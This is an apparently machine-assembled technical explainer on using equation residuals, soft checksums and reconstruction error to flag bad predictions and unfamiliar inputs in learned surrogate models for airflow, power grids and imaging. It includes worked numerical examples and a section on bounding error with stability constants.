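# Using a learned model's own residual to detect prediction errors and out-of-distribution inputs at run time

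## What a residual is and how it differs from the error

A surrogate is a learned model that replaces a slower simulation or calculation. Engineers and scientists train it on a conventional solver's results, and it then returns answers in a fraction of a second, usually without an error bar or warning. Many of the quantities surrogates predict must satisfy a known equation, and the residual is the amount left over when the prediction is put into that equation. Computing the residual doesn't require the true answer, so it is an obvious candidate for an alarm that runs alongside the surrogate. But users care about the error, which is the difference between the prediction and the true answer, and the error can be large even when the residual is small.

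### A surrogate for the air round a wing

Cenzato, Karch and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Wing*, simulated the airflow around 194 versions of a racing car's front wing at several heights above the road. Each simulation took about 560 seconds on 320 processor cores, or some 50 core-hours, which is a lot for a team that wants to try hundreds of shapes within months. Mehta (2026), in *DD-RNO*, reports that a trained network takes about 144 milliseconds for a two-dimensional wing section, roughly 10,000 times faster than a conventional solver.

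The solver works from partial differential equations, which relate the rates at which quantities change in space and time. For air, the main quantities are velocity and pressure, and the Navier–Stokes equations, often in a time-averaged form, express the conservation of mass and momentum at every point. On their own, these equations have infinitely many solutions. Boundary conditions narrow them down by specifying what happens at the edges. For example, air might enter the wind tunnel at 50 metres per second and be still at the surface of the wing. If the flow changes with time, the solver also needs an initial condition, which is the state of the air at the start.

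Boundary conditions are easy to underrate. In *AeroZoo*, Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) placed the same car in four enclosures with the same main inlet speed. The force coefficient along the main stream was 0.55 in the enclosure with a second air inlet, compared with 0.026 without the second inlet.

A solver takes whole functions as input, such as the inflow at every point of the inlet, and produces a whole solution field. A neural operator is a network that learns this kind of map, whereas an ordinary regression model maps one short list of numbers to another. Many flow surrogates are neural operators.

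Problems arise when a model is used away from its training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or conditions a model meets in use and those in its training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those the model was trained on. Researchers often create OOD inputs on purpose. *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (2025) describes a test set of 496 wing-section cases whose Reynolds numbers (the ratio of inertia to viscosity in the flow) lie in ranges absent from the training set.

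The output can look normal when this happens. NVIDIA's software documentation, *Uncertainty Quantification*, gives the example of a network trained on one style of car body. For another style, the network produces a plausible pressure field with a much larger error, and the result "looks no different from an accurate prediction". Occasionally a physically absurd output reveals the error, but most failures are harder to spot. In *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied their surrogate to thin, strongly curved wing sections for a Mars drone, well outside its training data. For one section it predicted a drag coefficient of −0.156, which would mean that the air pulled the drone forward.

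### Residual and error

Write the problem as f(x) = b. Here b is the given data, f is the operation that the equation performs, and x is the unknown answer. The surrogate supplies a prediction x̂. Then:

- error: e = x̂ − x
- residual: r = b − f(x̂)

Computing the error requires the true solution x, which is unavailable at run time; if it were known, the surrogate would be unnecessary. The residual can be computed at run time because it uses only quantities that are already available. It also takes little computation, since evaluating f(x̂) means applying the equation once, whereas finding x means solving the equation, which takes the 560 seconds.

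For a flow, one part of f is the conservation of mass. If u and v are the two components of velocity in a plane, air at low speed satisfies ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0, which means that as much air leaves any small patch as enters it. *NeuroForge* (Jabbary and Ghanavati, 2026) substitutes the predicted velocities into this equation, and the predicted velocities and pressures into two more equations for momentum. The residual at a grid point consists of the values of the three left-hand sides there, which would all be zero if the prediction satisfied the equations. Averaging its size over the grid gives one number for the whole prediction.

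Checking a prediction against the flow equations requires values in the air around the wing. The networks that Cenzato and colleagues compared output only pressure and friction on the wing's surface, so they would also have to predict values in the surrounding air before their predictions could be checked this way.

For most flows the exact solution is also unavailable, so researchers use a trusted solver's answer, called a reference solution, as the "true answer" when they measure the error. If the equation describes real air badly, neither the residual nor this error will reveal it.

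The word has two other common meanings, which cause confusion. In statistics, a residual is an observed value minus the value that a fitted model gives for it, such as a person's measured weight minus the weight that a fitted line gives for someone of that height. For a surrogate's test cases, this residual is the error as defined above, up to a sign, and it is unavailable at run time because calculating it requires an observation. NVIDIA uses "residual" in the same document for both the mismatch in the physical equations and the true value minus the predicted one, divided by the predicted spread. A residual connection is a part of a network's architecture, not a check on its predictions. It adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn the difference.

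### A small example in which the two disagree

Two equations in two unknowns are enough to show the difficulty. Let A be the matrix with 1 and 0.001 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let the true answer be x = (1, 1). The problem Ax = b then reads

1 · x₁ = 1
0.001 · x₂ = 0.001

so b = (1, 0.001). Suppose one surrogate predicts P = (1.1, 1) and another predicts Q = (1, 2).

| | Prediction | Error | Size of error | Residual b − Ax̂ | Size of residual |
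|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1.1, 1) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| Q | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, −0.001) | 0.001 |

Q's error is ten times P's, but its residual is a hundred times smaller, so choosing by smaller residual would select the less accurate of the two.

Since b = Ax, the residual is r = A(x − x̂) = −Ae, which is the error multiplied by the matrix, with its sign reversed. An error in x₁ appears in the residual at full size, but an error in x₂ is scaled down by a factor of 1,000 because the second equation hardly depends on x₂. If the 0.001 were zero, an error in x₂ would not change the residual at all (a null mode). Multiplying the second equation by 1,000 makes the residual in this example as large as the error. A flow simulation has millions of coupled unknowns, so the right multipliers can't be found by inspection.

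In real flows too, the error that accompanies a given residual depends on where the approximate solution came from. Lei and colleagues compared their surrogate's solutions for the air around wing sections with those from a conventional solver that they stopped before it converged, matching the two sets so that their residuals were about equal. The median squared error was 1.80 × 10⁻⁴ for the surrogate and 7.65 × 10⁻³ for the solver, about 42 times as large. The surrogate was more accurate in this experiment, but that isn't guaranteed elsewhere.

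### Where the idea comes from

Numerical analysts relied on residuals long before anyone trained a surrogate. An iterative solver improves a guess step by step, and usually stops once the residual is small enough. In *SuperWing*, a collection of 28,856 wing simulations, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) counted a run as converged when its residual fell below 10⁻¹⁰. They kept only the runs whose lift had also varied by less than 0.0005 over the last ten iterations.

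Stopping rules led to the harder question of how much error a given residual corresponds to, which is the subject of a-posteriori error estimation. In the classical approach, as Jabbary and Ghanavati summarise it, a residual must be weighted before it gives an estimate of the error. The weights come from solving a second, "adjoint" problem, and they measure how strongly a residual at each place affects the quantity of interest. For x₂ in the example above, the weight on the second equation is 1,000.

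The practice of monitoring a residual while a system runs owes more to control engineering. Since the 1970s, engineers have run a mathematical model alongside a machine, given both the same inputs, and subtracted the model's output from the sensor readings. In a healthy machine the difference stays near zero apart from noise, and a difference beyond some threshold suggests a fault. This method assumes the model is correct and uses it to check the machine. With a surrogate, the equation is assumed correct and is used to check the prediction, without a sensor. Setting the threshold involves the same tradeoff in both cases, since a lower threshold catches more faults but also causes more false alarms.

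### Four jobs for a residual

People use residuals for at least four purposes, and success at one is weak evidence about the others.

The most modest use of the residual is to rank predictions so that the most doubtful get attention. Ranking needs no units and no guarantee, only that larger residuals mostly go with larger errors. It can fail, as P and Q show. But a single surrogate may make similar mistakes from case to case, and then the ranking can be reasonably accurate. For a strong wing-section surrogate, Jabbary and Ghanavati found a rank correlation of 0.61 between residual and error, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

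Bounding the error is much more demanding, because it requires a number that the error cannot exceed. Finding that number takes a stability constant, which limits how large the error can be for a residual of a given size (in the example it is 1,000). It also helps greatly if the residual is zero at the right answer. Jabbary and Ghanavati's is not, because they evaluate a simplified form of the equations in which even the reference solution has a nonzero residual, called a residual floor. They therefore use the residual to rank cases and compute their error bands another way.

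A residual can also flag OOD inputs, but only indirectly, because the formula b − f(x̂) does not involve the training data. It flags an unfamiliar input only if the input produces a poor prediction and that prediction noticeably violates the equation.

The evidence on correcting predictions with residuals looks contradictory at first because the result depends on how the residual is used. For example, Q has residual r = (0, −0.001). Solving Ac = r gives the correction c = (0, −1), and adding c to Q gives exactly (1, 1). Another method uses the same residual but repeatedly moves the prediction in the direction that reduces the squared residual fastest. With a step length of 1, it moves x₂ by one millionth on the first step and takes about 700,000 steps to halve the error.

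Lei and colleagues corrected the network's prediction with Newton's method, which solves a linear system repeatedly because the flow equations are nonlinear. Over 16,399 cases, this cut the median squared error from 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.8 × 10⁻¹². Jabbary and Ghanavati instead trained a second network to correct the first. In one test, the error fell with more rounds of correction while the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.62, and they concluded that the residual makes a poor target for correction. The two results are compatible. Lei and colleagues reduced the residual of the same equations that define their reference solution, so zero was the right target, but it would not be if the reference solution itself left a nonzero residual (a residual floor).

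### Out-of-distribution and wrong are different properties

An OOD detector differs from an error detector because, in practice, some unfamiliar inputs have small errors and some familiar inputs have large ones. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2025) separates the two properties by plotting how unfamiliar each case scores against how large its error is.

Sharpe and colleagues trained a network called ISLA without any examples of one family of shapes, such as rounded blobs or machine parts, and then tested it on that family. Although these inputs were OOD, its velocity error was no larger than that of a version trained on all the families. When the researchers instead withheld types of enclosure or arrangements of inlets and outlets, the error grew by a factor of 3.8 to 8.4. How new an input looks is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error unless one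 also knows what is new about it.

The opposite case also occurred in the same benchmark. On a random split, where test cases resemble training cases, ISLA's predictions for about 2% of test cases were still no better than assuming that air moves everywhere at the inlet velocity. For another network, GeoTransolver, the share was 14%. Cenzato and colleagues saw the same pattern with GAOT, a network that predicted lift well for most wings of familiar types but made large errors on a handful.

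A residual depends on the prediction and the equation, so it is a kind of error detector. If a surrogate predicts accurately on a novel shape, a residual alarm should not go off, which is the right behaviour when the goal is only to catch bad predictions. To detect drift in the inputs, it is better to test the inputs themselves.

Whether a prediction counts as wrong depends on what the user does with it. In tests by Cenzato and colleagues on wing profiles absent from its training data, GeoTransolver's average error was 4.7% for lift and 19% for drag, so its predictions might be good enough for an engineer who needs lift but mislead one who needs drag. Even an error of half a per cent can matter. In a design search by Lei and colleagues, the twisting force on a wing section had to stay above −0.092 in their units. The surrogate predicted −0.09181, which met the limit, but the solver gave −0.09226,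 which did not.

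## Choosing and computing a residual to monitor

The choice of residual depends on what the surrogate outputs and what conditions any correct output must satisfy. For example, a flow field must conserve mass, and the voltages in a power grid must account for all the power entering and leaving it. If nobody can write down such a condition, engineers can train the network to satisfy an artificial one, although this gives weaker evidence.

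### Equations for a whole field

Computing an equation residual requires predictions of every quantity in the equation, at points close enough together to give decent estimates of the derivatives from differences between neighbours. It also requires the equation's coefficients, such as the viscosity of the air. Qiu, Dahmen and Chen (2026) found in *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* that evaluating a residual together with the gradient they needed for training took between 1/500 and 1/30 of the computation needed to solve the problem by the finite-element method, a standard technique that divides the region into small cells.

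A high residual means that either the prediction violates the equation somewhere or the monitor evaluates the equation inaccurately, and the value alone isn't enough to tell which.

The form of the equation also affects which errors the residual can detect. One test problem from Qiu and colleagues is a diffusion problem that could describe heat in a plate with sixteen square inclusions of another material. The conductivity and one part of the heat source are constant within each material and jump at the edges. If a monitor evaluates the equation at separate points inside the materials, as is common, that part of the source drops out, because it enters the equation only through its derivative, which is zero at those points. The residual is then zero for the solution of a different problem, one without that part of the source. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by having the network predict the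 heat flux as well as the temperature, in a format that forces the flux leaving one material to equal the flux entering the next.

When several equations apply, computing a separate residual for each can help show which outputs are wrong. In *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025) trained a surrogate for plasma, an electrically conducting gas, in a magnetic field. The plasma obeys five equations, which involve different sets of outputs. One of them, ∇·B = 0, contains only the magnetic field B, so a large residual suggests an error in the magnetic-field outputs rather than in density or pressure.

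### Power balance in a grid

Some constraints contain no derivatives. At every junction of an electricity grid, or bus, the power flowing in must equal the power flowing out. A power-flow surrogate takes the power that generators supply and customers draw, and predicts the voltage at each bus as a magnitude V and a phase angle θ. Okoyomon, Yaniv and Goebel (2025), in *Evaluating Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Flow Prediction*, write the mismatch in active power at bus i as

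ΔPᵢ = Pᵢ − Σₖ VᵢVₖ (Gᵢₖ cos(θᵢ − θₖ) + Bᵢₖ sin(θᵢ − θₖ))

where Pᵢ is the known net supply at the bus and G and B describe the lines. A similar equation covers reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and lines without doing net work. The check needs up-to-date line data, including which switches are open, and costs one short sum per bus. A high value means that the predicted voltages would have power appearing or vanishing at that bus, unless the line data are wrong.

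When the equations have no derivatives to approximate, a converged solver leaves almost no residual. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) reports that the reference solver's largest mismatch at any bus is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per unit, the relative unit that grid engineers use.

The residual depends heavily on the direction of the error. Suppose a short line with B = 100 joins two buses. If the surrogate predicts an angle 0.001 radians (about 0.06 degrees) too high at one end, the flow along the line is wrong by about 0.1 per unit, or 10 megawatts on a 100-megawatt base. If it predicts both angles 0.001 radians too high, the flow doesn't change.

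In *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent*, Kim, Conrad and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a 2,224-bus model of Great Britain's grid. They extracted the main patterns along which voltages vary in the training solutions, 16 for magnitudes and 16 for angles. At the median, errors in other directions produced 1,563 times as much imbalance as equally large errors along those patterns.

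Ranking models by this residual can favor one that doesn't respond to the load at all. In the same study, a baseline that always predicts each bus's average voltage had a mean power imbalance of 0.121 per unit, while three of the four neural networks had larger imbalances, between 0.27 and 1.30. The baseline's voltage magnitudes were slightly more accurate than those of the three networks, but its angles were off by 6.8 degrees, compared with 1.1 to 2.7 degrees for the networks.

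### Measurements and late observations

In image reconstruction, a network turns a scanner's raw readings into an image. A monitor can check the image by calculating the readings it should have produced and subtracting the actual readings. *No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty* (Katende, 2026) writes this data residual as ‖Hu − y‖, where u is the reconstructed state, H is a model of the measuring process and y holds the readings. The check requires an accurate H and one simulated scan. A high value means that the image is inconsistent with the scan or that H is wrong, perhaps because the patient moved.

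A low data residual is weaker evidence than a high one, because a wrong image can also fit the readings. Suppose a scan records only the sum of two pixels, and the reading is 10. If the true image is (2, 8) and the network returns (5, 5), the data residual is zero. Scans from a limited range of angles lose information in a similar way. Katende therefore treats a good fit to the readings as necessary but not sufficient, and adds separate residuals for the physical equation and the boundary conditions. Katende also includes the gradient of the training loss, which, for a network fitted afresh to each case, shows whether fitting had finished. These quantities have different units, so Katende weights them and fixes the weights before comparing reconstructions. Even the true image leaves a data residual about as large as the measurement noise, so a value far below that suggests that the network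 has reproduced the noise.

For a forecast, the residual is the difference between the predicted value and the value later measured. If a surrogate predicts at three o'clock that a river will stand at 2.40 metres at four o'clock, and the gauge then reads 2.65, the residual is 0.25 metres. Computing it takes one subtraction, but it is available only an hour after the forecast, so it can help someone decide whether to trust the next forecast but not this one. A large residual may come from a bad forecast, a faulty gauge or an event missing from the inputs, such as an opened sluice. Residuals smaller than the gauge's error are uninformative, and because single residuals are noisy, monitors usually smooth them over time.

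### Soft checksums

For some surrogates no useful equation is available. Lauer, Blake and Freund (2024), in *Soft Checksums to Flag Untrustworthy Machine Learning Surrogate Predictions*, borrowed an idea from data transmission, in which the sender appends check digits calculated from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a disagreement reveals a corrupted message. The version for surrogates works as follows:

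1. Choose a function of the outputs. Lauer and colleagues tried the plain sum of all outputs, and the sine of a small multiple of that sum.
2. Give the network one extra output. Train it to equal the chosen function of the true answer, while the ordinary outputs learn the answer itself.
3. Optionally, reward disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. Lauer and colleagues drew random inputs 20% to 25% outside the range of the training data, and rewarded the network there for an extra output that did not match its ordinary ones. This step needs no true answers.
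4. Set the threshold so that 99% of held-out familiar cases pass.
5. At run time, apply the function to the ordinary outputs and compare the result with the extra output. Flag the prediction if the gap exceeds the threshold.

The idea is that training makes the two numbers match on familiar data, but not necessarily elsewhere. The check adds almost no computation at run time because both numbers come from the same pass through the network, but it requires training the network with the extra output.

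Lauer and colleagues tested the check on a surrogate model that uses 87 inputs to predict 85 outputs describing how hot, dense matter absorbs radiation. The conventional calculation of this absorption takes between 10% and 90% of a fusion simulation's running time. They divided the density-temperature plane with a line, trained the surrogate on one side, and counted how many cases from the other side the check failed to flag.

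| What the training rewarded or penalised | OOD cases missed, sum | OOD cases missed, sine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer and the extra output | 8.93% | 3.84% |
| The same, plus a penalty for disagreement on familiar data | 11.08% | 6.31% |
| The same as the top row, plus a reward for disagreement on unfamiliar data | 4.76% | 1.64% |
| All of these | 13.64% | 7.30% |

The penalty for disagreement on familiar data made detection worse. Lauer and colleagues suggest that it gives the extra output two conflicting targets, since the function of the true answer and the function of the predicted answer differ slightly. The network may also learn to make the gap small on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones. This is easy for the sum if the last layer is linear, as it usually is in regression. If the extra output's weights equal the sum of the other outputs' weights, the gap is zero for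 every input and the alarm never goes off. A sine is harder to reproduce, which would fit its lower miss rates.

These rates probably overstate how well the method would perform in general, because they come from one dataset and the settings depended on the OOD cases used in the test. The study also does not compare the method with other detectors. The rates measure detection of unfamiliar inputs rather than bad predictions, although the gap did tend to grow with the error on OOD cases. Lauer and colleagues point out that where the outputs must already conserve a quantity, such as mass in a chemical reaction, that quantity can replace the artificial function.

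### Reconstruction error and its failures

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Its reconstruction error is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Engineers train the autoencoder on the same inputs as the surrogate and hope that it will reconstruct unfamiliar inputs poorly. Computing the error requires a pass through this second network, but no equation or true answers. A high error means that the input is unlike the training data, but it doesn't directly measure the surrogate's error.

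Reconstruction error often fails to flag unfamiliar inputs, because compression learned on one set of data can work well on quite different data. The simplest case is a linear autoencoder that compresses two numbers into one. Suppose the training points lie on the line y = 2x, with x between 0 and 1. The autoencoder learns the line but not the range of the training data along it. It therefore reconstructs the distant point (100, 200) with zero error, while (0.5, 1.1), which is close to the training data, gets an error of 0.045. Deep networks have the same weakness in less obvious forms. In image tests, autoencoders trained on photographs of varied objects have often reconstructed pictures of house numbers, which contain less detail, more accurately than new photographs like those in the training set.

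Applying the method to the surrogate's output instead of its input doesn't remove the problem. The voltage patterns that Kim and colleagues extracted amount to a linear autoencoder for grid solutions, centered on the average training solution, which it reconstructs perfectly. The baseline that ignores the load and always predicts that average would therefore have a reconstruction error of zero, even though its angles are wrong by 6.8 degrees.

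### A residual without physics: boxes in photographs

In one common task, a vision-language model receives a picture and a description of an object, and writes the coordinates of a box around that object. In *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare this box with a second one, which they calculate from the model's internal state just before it writes the first coordinate. They fit a linear map to predict the model's own boxes from that state, and use its prediction as the second box. Fitting the map requires pictures, descriptions and access to the model's internals, but no correct boxes.

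The self-prediction residual is 1 − IoU, where IoU (intersection over union) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The residual ranges from 0 for identical boxes to 1 for boxes that don't overlap. For example, two 10-by-10 boxes offset sideways by 5 share an area of 50 and cover a total of 150, so the IoU is 1/3 and the residual is about 0.67.

The residual measures whether the written answer differs from the one that usually follows such an internal state. It uses no independent information about the picture, so if the internal state already corresponds to the wrong object, both boxes will tend to land on that object and the residual will be small.

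The second box is crude. For three models on the main test list, it was correct in 39% to 47% of cases, compared with 85% to 88% for the written box. The residual still helped catch boxes around the wrong object. Cui and colleagues added it, at half weight, to another score that needs no correct boxes, and assumed that people would review the most suspicious fifth of the answers. Averaged over six models, the share of wrong-object boxes that the review would catch rose from 50.5% to 60.7%, while the share of all errors caught rose only from 51.8% to 52.4%. The residual therefore mainly changed which errors the reviewers would find. That could still be useful for a robot arm that can tolerate a loose box but must not grasp the wrong object, though all of these tests used one family of photographs.

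### From the flow equations to a grid of numbers

An equation residual takes more work to set up than any of the learned checks. For steady flow in a plane, Jabbary and Ghanavati combine the mass residual ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y with two momentum residuals:

- momentum along x: r_x = u ∂u/∂x + v ∂u/∂y + ∂p/∂x − ν ∇²u
- momentum along y: r_y = u ∂v/∂x + v ∂v/∂y + ∂p/∂y − ν ∇²v

Here p is the pressure divided by the density, and ∇²u is the sum of the second derivatives of u along x and y. The viscosity ν combines the air's own viscosity with an "eddy viscosity" that represents mixing by turbulence. The network also has to predict the eddy viscosity.

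Differences between neighbouring grid values approximate the derivatives. If h is the grid spacing, the slope ∂u/∂x at a point is roughly the value on its right minus the value on its left, divided by 2h. As a row of weights, or stencil, this is (−1, 0, 1)/2h. The stencil for ∇²u adds the four neighbours, subtracts four times the central value and divides by h². At the edge of the grid, where a neighbour is missing, one-sided formulas replace these stencils.

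A convolutional layer in a neural network slides a small set of weights across a grid, just as a stencil calculation does, so Gopakumar and colleagues load the stencils into such layers as fixed weights. On an ordinary processor, this ran 1,000 times faster than an equivalent calculation in NumPy, a standard numerical library. For a linear equation, one can add the stencils together and compute the whole residual with a single convolution. The flow equations multiply velocities by derivatives, so each derivative needs its own convolution before the multiplication.

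Sign errors are easy to make when computing derivatives by convolution. Mathematical convolution flips the stencil, which reverses the sign of a first derivative, but the "convolution" in most deep-learning software doesn't flip it. Gopakumar and colleagues' printed example subtracts a term that the equation above it adds. Testing the code on a field with a known derivative can catch such errors. For u = x², it should return 2x.

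Simple stencils also require a regular grid, but many surrogates predict values at scattered points. The workflow in NVIDIA's *Guardrails*, a set of experimental checks for physics models, interpolates the prediction onto a volume mesh and then computes the mass and momentum residuals. Interpolation adds its own errors, and taking derivatives magnifies them.

### Walls, edges and starting states

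The flow equations don't apply inside a solid, so Jabbary and Ghanavati set the residual to zero there. The average should then include only the fluid cells. Otherwise a thicker wing lowers the average just by filling more of the grid with zeros. The monitor also needs a rule for cells next to the wall, since an ordinary stencil there uses values from inside the solid.

Boundary conditions also have residuals. For the condition that air is still at the wall, Jabbary and Ghanavati penalise any speed in a thin band of fluid around the wing, with a weight that fades over about three cells. At the outer edge of the grid, they penalise departures from the oncoming wind. Both terms are approximations and are slightly above zero even for a correct flow, because air a cell or two from the wing is moving and the wake is still slower than the wind when it leaves the grid.

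It is worth checking that the code tests the intended boundary condition. Gopakumar and colleagues describe their boundaries as periodic, so whatever leaves on one side re-enters on the other, but their printed formula sets the slope at the boundary to zero. A periodic flow can have a steep slope there, and the formula would then give it a high residual even though it satisfies the periodic condition.

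If a surrogate outputs the whole history, including the initial state, the residual also needs to compare the predicted initial state with the known one. This comparison is unnecessary when the surrogate takes the initial state as input and outputs only later states, because it doesn't predict the initial state.

### A worked example in one dimension

The equation u″ = 12x² between x = 0 and x = 1, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, has the exact solution u = x⁴. The stencil for the second derivative with grid spacing h is (1, −2, 1)/h². Applied to x⁴, it gives 12x² + 2h² instead of 12x². The extra 2h² is the truncation error from the finite spacing. The residual of the exact solution, meaning the right-hand side minus the stencil's result, is therefore −2h² at every interior point.

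The table gives the average size of the residual for the exact solution and three flawed predictions, on a coarse grid (h = 0.25) and a finer one (h = 0.05).

| Prediction | Largest error | Mean residual, h = 0.25 | Mean residual, h = 0.05 | Boundary residual at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ (exact) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0 |
| x⁴ + 0.01 sin(πx) | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0 |
| x⁴, but 0.01 too high at the midpoint | 0.01 | 0.255 | 0.847 | 0 |
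| x⁴ + 0.1x | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.005 | −0.1 |

On the coarse grid, the prediction with a smooth error of 0.01 sin(πx) has a lower residual than the exact solution, because the error's contribution happens to have the opposite sign to the truncation error and cancels part of it. On the finer grid, the flawed prediction's residual is about twelve times as high as the exact solution's.

But a finer grid also magnifies any jump between neighbouring points, because the residual divides by h². The two predictions with a largest error of 0.01 differ only in how smooth the error is, yet on the fine grid the one with a single wrong point scores fourteen times as high as the one with the smooth error. Networks often leave faint grainy noise in their predictions, which may dominate the residual even when it is harmless to the user. Gopakumar and colleagues saw this with a surrogate for waves. The prediction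 looked accurate, but the residual showed noise in places where the wave should have been absent.

The last row has by far the largest error, but that error shows up only in the boundary term. In the interior, the row's residual equals that of the exact solution on both grids, because adding 0.1x changes the slope but not the second derivative.

### Missing terms and units

The monitored equation should contain the same terms as the equation behind the training data. In the wing data that Jabbary and Ghanavati used, the eddy viscosity averages about five times the air's own viscosity, so a monitor that left it out would be checking a different flow. They include it but omit a term for its spatial variation, which is one reason their reference solutions leave a residual floor. A poorly predicted output can also distort a check on the others. One of their networks reproduced 99.6% of the eddy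 viscosity's variance and another only 67% to 70%, so the second network's momentum residual partly reflects errors in eddy viscosity rather than in velocity.

When a term in the residual takes too much computation, algebra can sometimes remove it. In *Learning the solution operator of standing waves with a Fourier neural operator*, Mou, Ammons and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to predict waves on deep water. One term in their equations depends on the flow below the surface, and computing it would require solving another equation at every instant. For an exact solution, that term equals the rate at which the surface rises, so they substitute the rate. The resulting residual uses only two of the network's three outputs and leaves the third unchecked.

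Raw residuals have units, so their values are hard to compare across cases. If the wind speed doubles, the terms in the mass equation double and most terms in the momentum equations quadruple, so an unscaled threshold would mostly flag fast flows. The usual remedy is to divide the mass residual by U/L and the momentum residuals by U²/L, where U is the wind speed and L is a length such as the wing's chord. Jabbary and Ghanavati instead combine the raw residuals into one magnitude and then divide by U²/L + U/L. At 50 metres per second and a length of 1 metre, the two terms in that divisor are 2,500 and 50, so the score depends almost entirely on the momentum residuals. Scaling each equation's residual before combining them avoids this.

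Another option is to divide the residual by the size of the terms in the equation. Mou and colleagues divide the root-mean-square residual by the root-mean-square size of its two dominant terms, which gives a dimensionless number. But they calculate those terms from the field they are checking, so a prediction that is far too large also has a large denominator, which limits its score. For very small waves, the denominator shrinks towards zero, which raises the score. Mou and colleagues had this problem with relative errors, which grew as the waves became smaller even though the absolute errors stayed small. Dividing by an input quantity, such as wind speed, avoids both problems when a suitable one exists.

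Dividing each case's residuals by a high percentile of those same residuals is a poor choice for an alarm because it removes most of the difference between good and bad cases. It may still give a clear map of the residuals within one prediction.

### One score for the case or one for each cell

An alarm needs a single number, and how the residuals are combined into that number determines what the alarm can detect. An average over all locations is stable but can hide a large local error. Of the four power-grid models that Kim and colleagues tested, the one with the lowest average imbalance before any correction, 0.093 per unit, had an imbalance of 19.8 at one bus, which grid operators would care about. An alarm based on the maximum would catch that error, but a single noisy location can also trigger it.

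Gopakumar and colleagues offer both a version that sets a separate limit for each cell and one that divides each cell's residual by its typical spread and takes the largest result over the whole prediction. The whole-prediction version gives much wider limits, 50 times as wide in a test on Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional relative of the flow equations. It is suited to deciding whether to accept a prediction, and the cell limits are suited to mapping doubtful regions.

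Such a map is less reliable than the overall score. For Jabbary and Ghanavati's strong wing surrogate, the rank correlation between residual and error was 0.61 across whole cases but only 0.22 across cells within a single case. In a related test on the averaged predictions of several networks, the cell-level correlation was 0.17, and it rose to 0.32 when they averaged over patches of 16 by 16 cells. A weak match makes physical sense, because the residual is large where the prediction breaks the equations, but the resulting error can spread. If a surrogate bends the flow wrongly at the nose of a wing and then continues it consistently, the downstream flow is wrong but still satisfies the equations.

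### A checklist before the first alarm

- List every output of the surrogate and mark those that appear in no monitored equation or condition. They need another check.
- Write out the equation that the reference solver used, including its coefficients, and note each term that the monitor omits or approximates.
- Convert the outputs back to physical units before taking derivatives, since most networks work with rescaled values.
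- Run the code on a formula with known derivatives, and on a field that deliberately breaks one boundary condition.
- Decide which cells near walls count, and average over the fluid only.
- Scale each equation's residual separately, by a quantity that the prediction can't inflate if possible.
- Compute the same residual on reference solutions, with the same code and grid, over the full range of inputs. Mou and colleagues got between 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for theirs, so their monitor can't tell a prediction at that level from a reference solution.
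- Halve the grid spacing for a few reference solutions. With the central stencils above, truncation error should fall to about a quarter. If the residual hardly moves, look for a missing term, a wrong coefficient or errors in the reference data.
- Store the residual of each equation and the map as well as the final score, so that someone can find out later why the alarm went off.

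## Turning a residual into an error bound

A residual is measured in the units of the equation, so an engineer can't read off from it whether the drag is wrong by 1% or by half. Converting it into a limit on the error takes a stability constant, a number C for which

size of error ≤ C × size of residual

holds for every possible prediction. For some problems C is easy to find and the limit is close to the true error. For others C is so large that the limit is useless, and for turbulent flow around a wing there is no usable value. All such bounds assume that the true answer leaves no residual in the monitored equation, so they fail for a monitor that omits terms.

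### Linear equations

In the linear problem Ax = b, the residual r and the error e satisfy r = −Ae. If A has an inverse, then e = −A⁻¹r. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimates on this identity. But computing A⁻¹r means solving a system as large as the original, so the simplest bound replaces A⁻¹ with a single number.

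A matrix changes the length of a vector by a factor that depends on the vector's direction. The smallest of these factors is the smallest singular value, σ_min. Writing ‖e‖ for the length of e, this means that ‖r‖ = ‖Ae‖ ≥ σ_min‖e‖, and therefore

‖e‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / σ_min

The stability constant is 1/σ_min. The largest factor, σ_max, gives a limit from below in the same way: ‖e‖ ≥ ‖r‖ / σ_max.

For the matrix with 1 and 0.001 on its diagonal, σ_min is 0.001 and σ_max is 1. The two earlier predictions then have these bounds:

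| | Size of residual | Lower bound | True error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Q | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

The upper bound is exact for Q because Q's error is entirely in x₂, the direction that A shrinks most. For P it is 1,000 times too high. A residual of size 0.1 could come from an error of 0.1 in x₁ or 100 in x₂, and a bound based only on the residual's size must cover the larger error. P still looks worse than Q, because multiplying every residual by the same constant doesn't change their order.

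Multiplying the second equation by 1,000, as suggested earlier, makes both singular values 1 and all four bounds exact. The constant therefore depends not only on the physics but also on how the equations are written and how the error is measured.

Finding σ_min for a large matrix takes many solves, which is worthwhile only if A stays fixed while b changes, as when analyzing one structure under many loads. The usual iterative methods approach σ_min from above, so stopping them early gives an estimate of 1/σ_min that is too small, and the result is no longer a bound.

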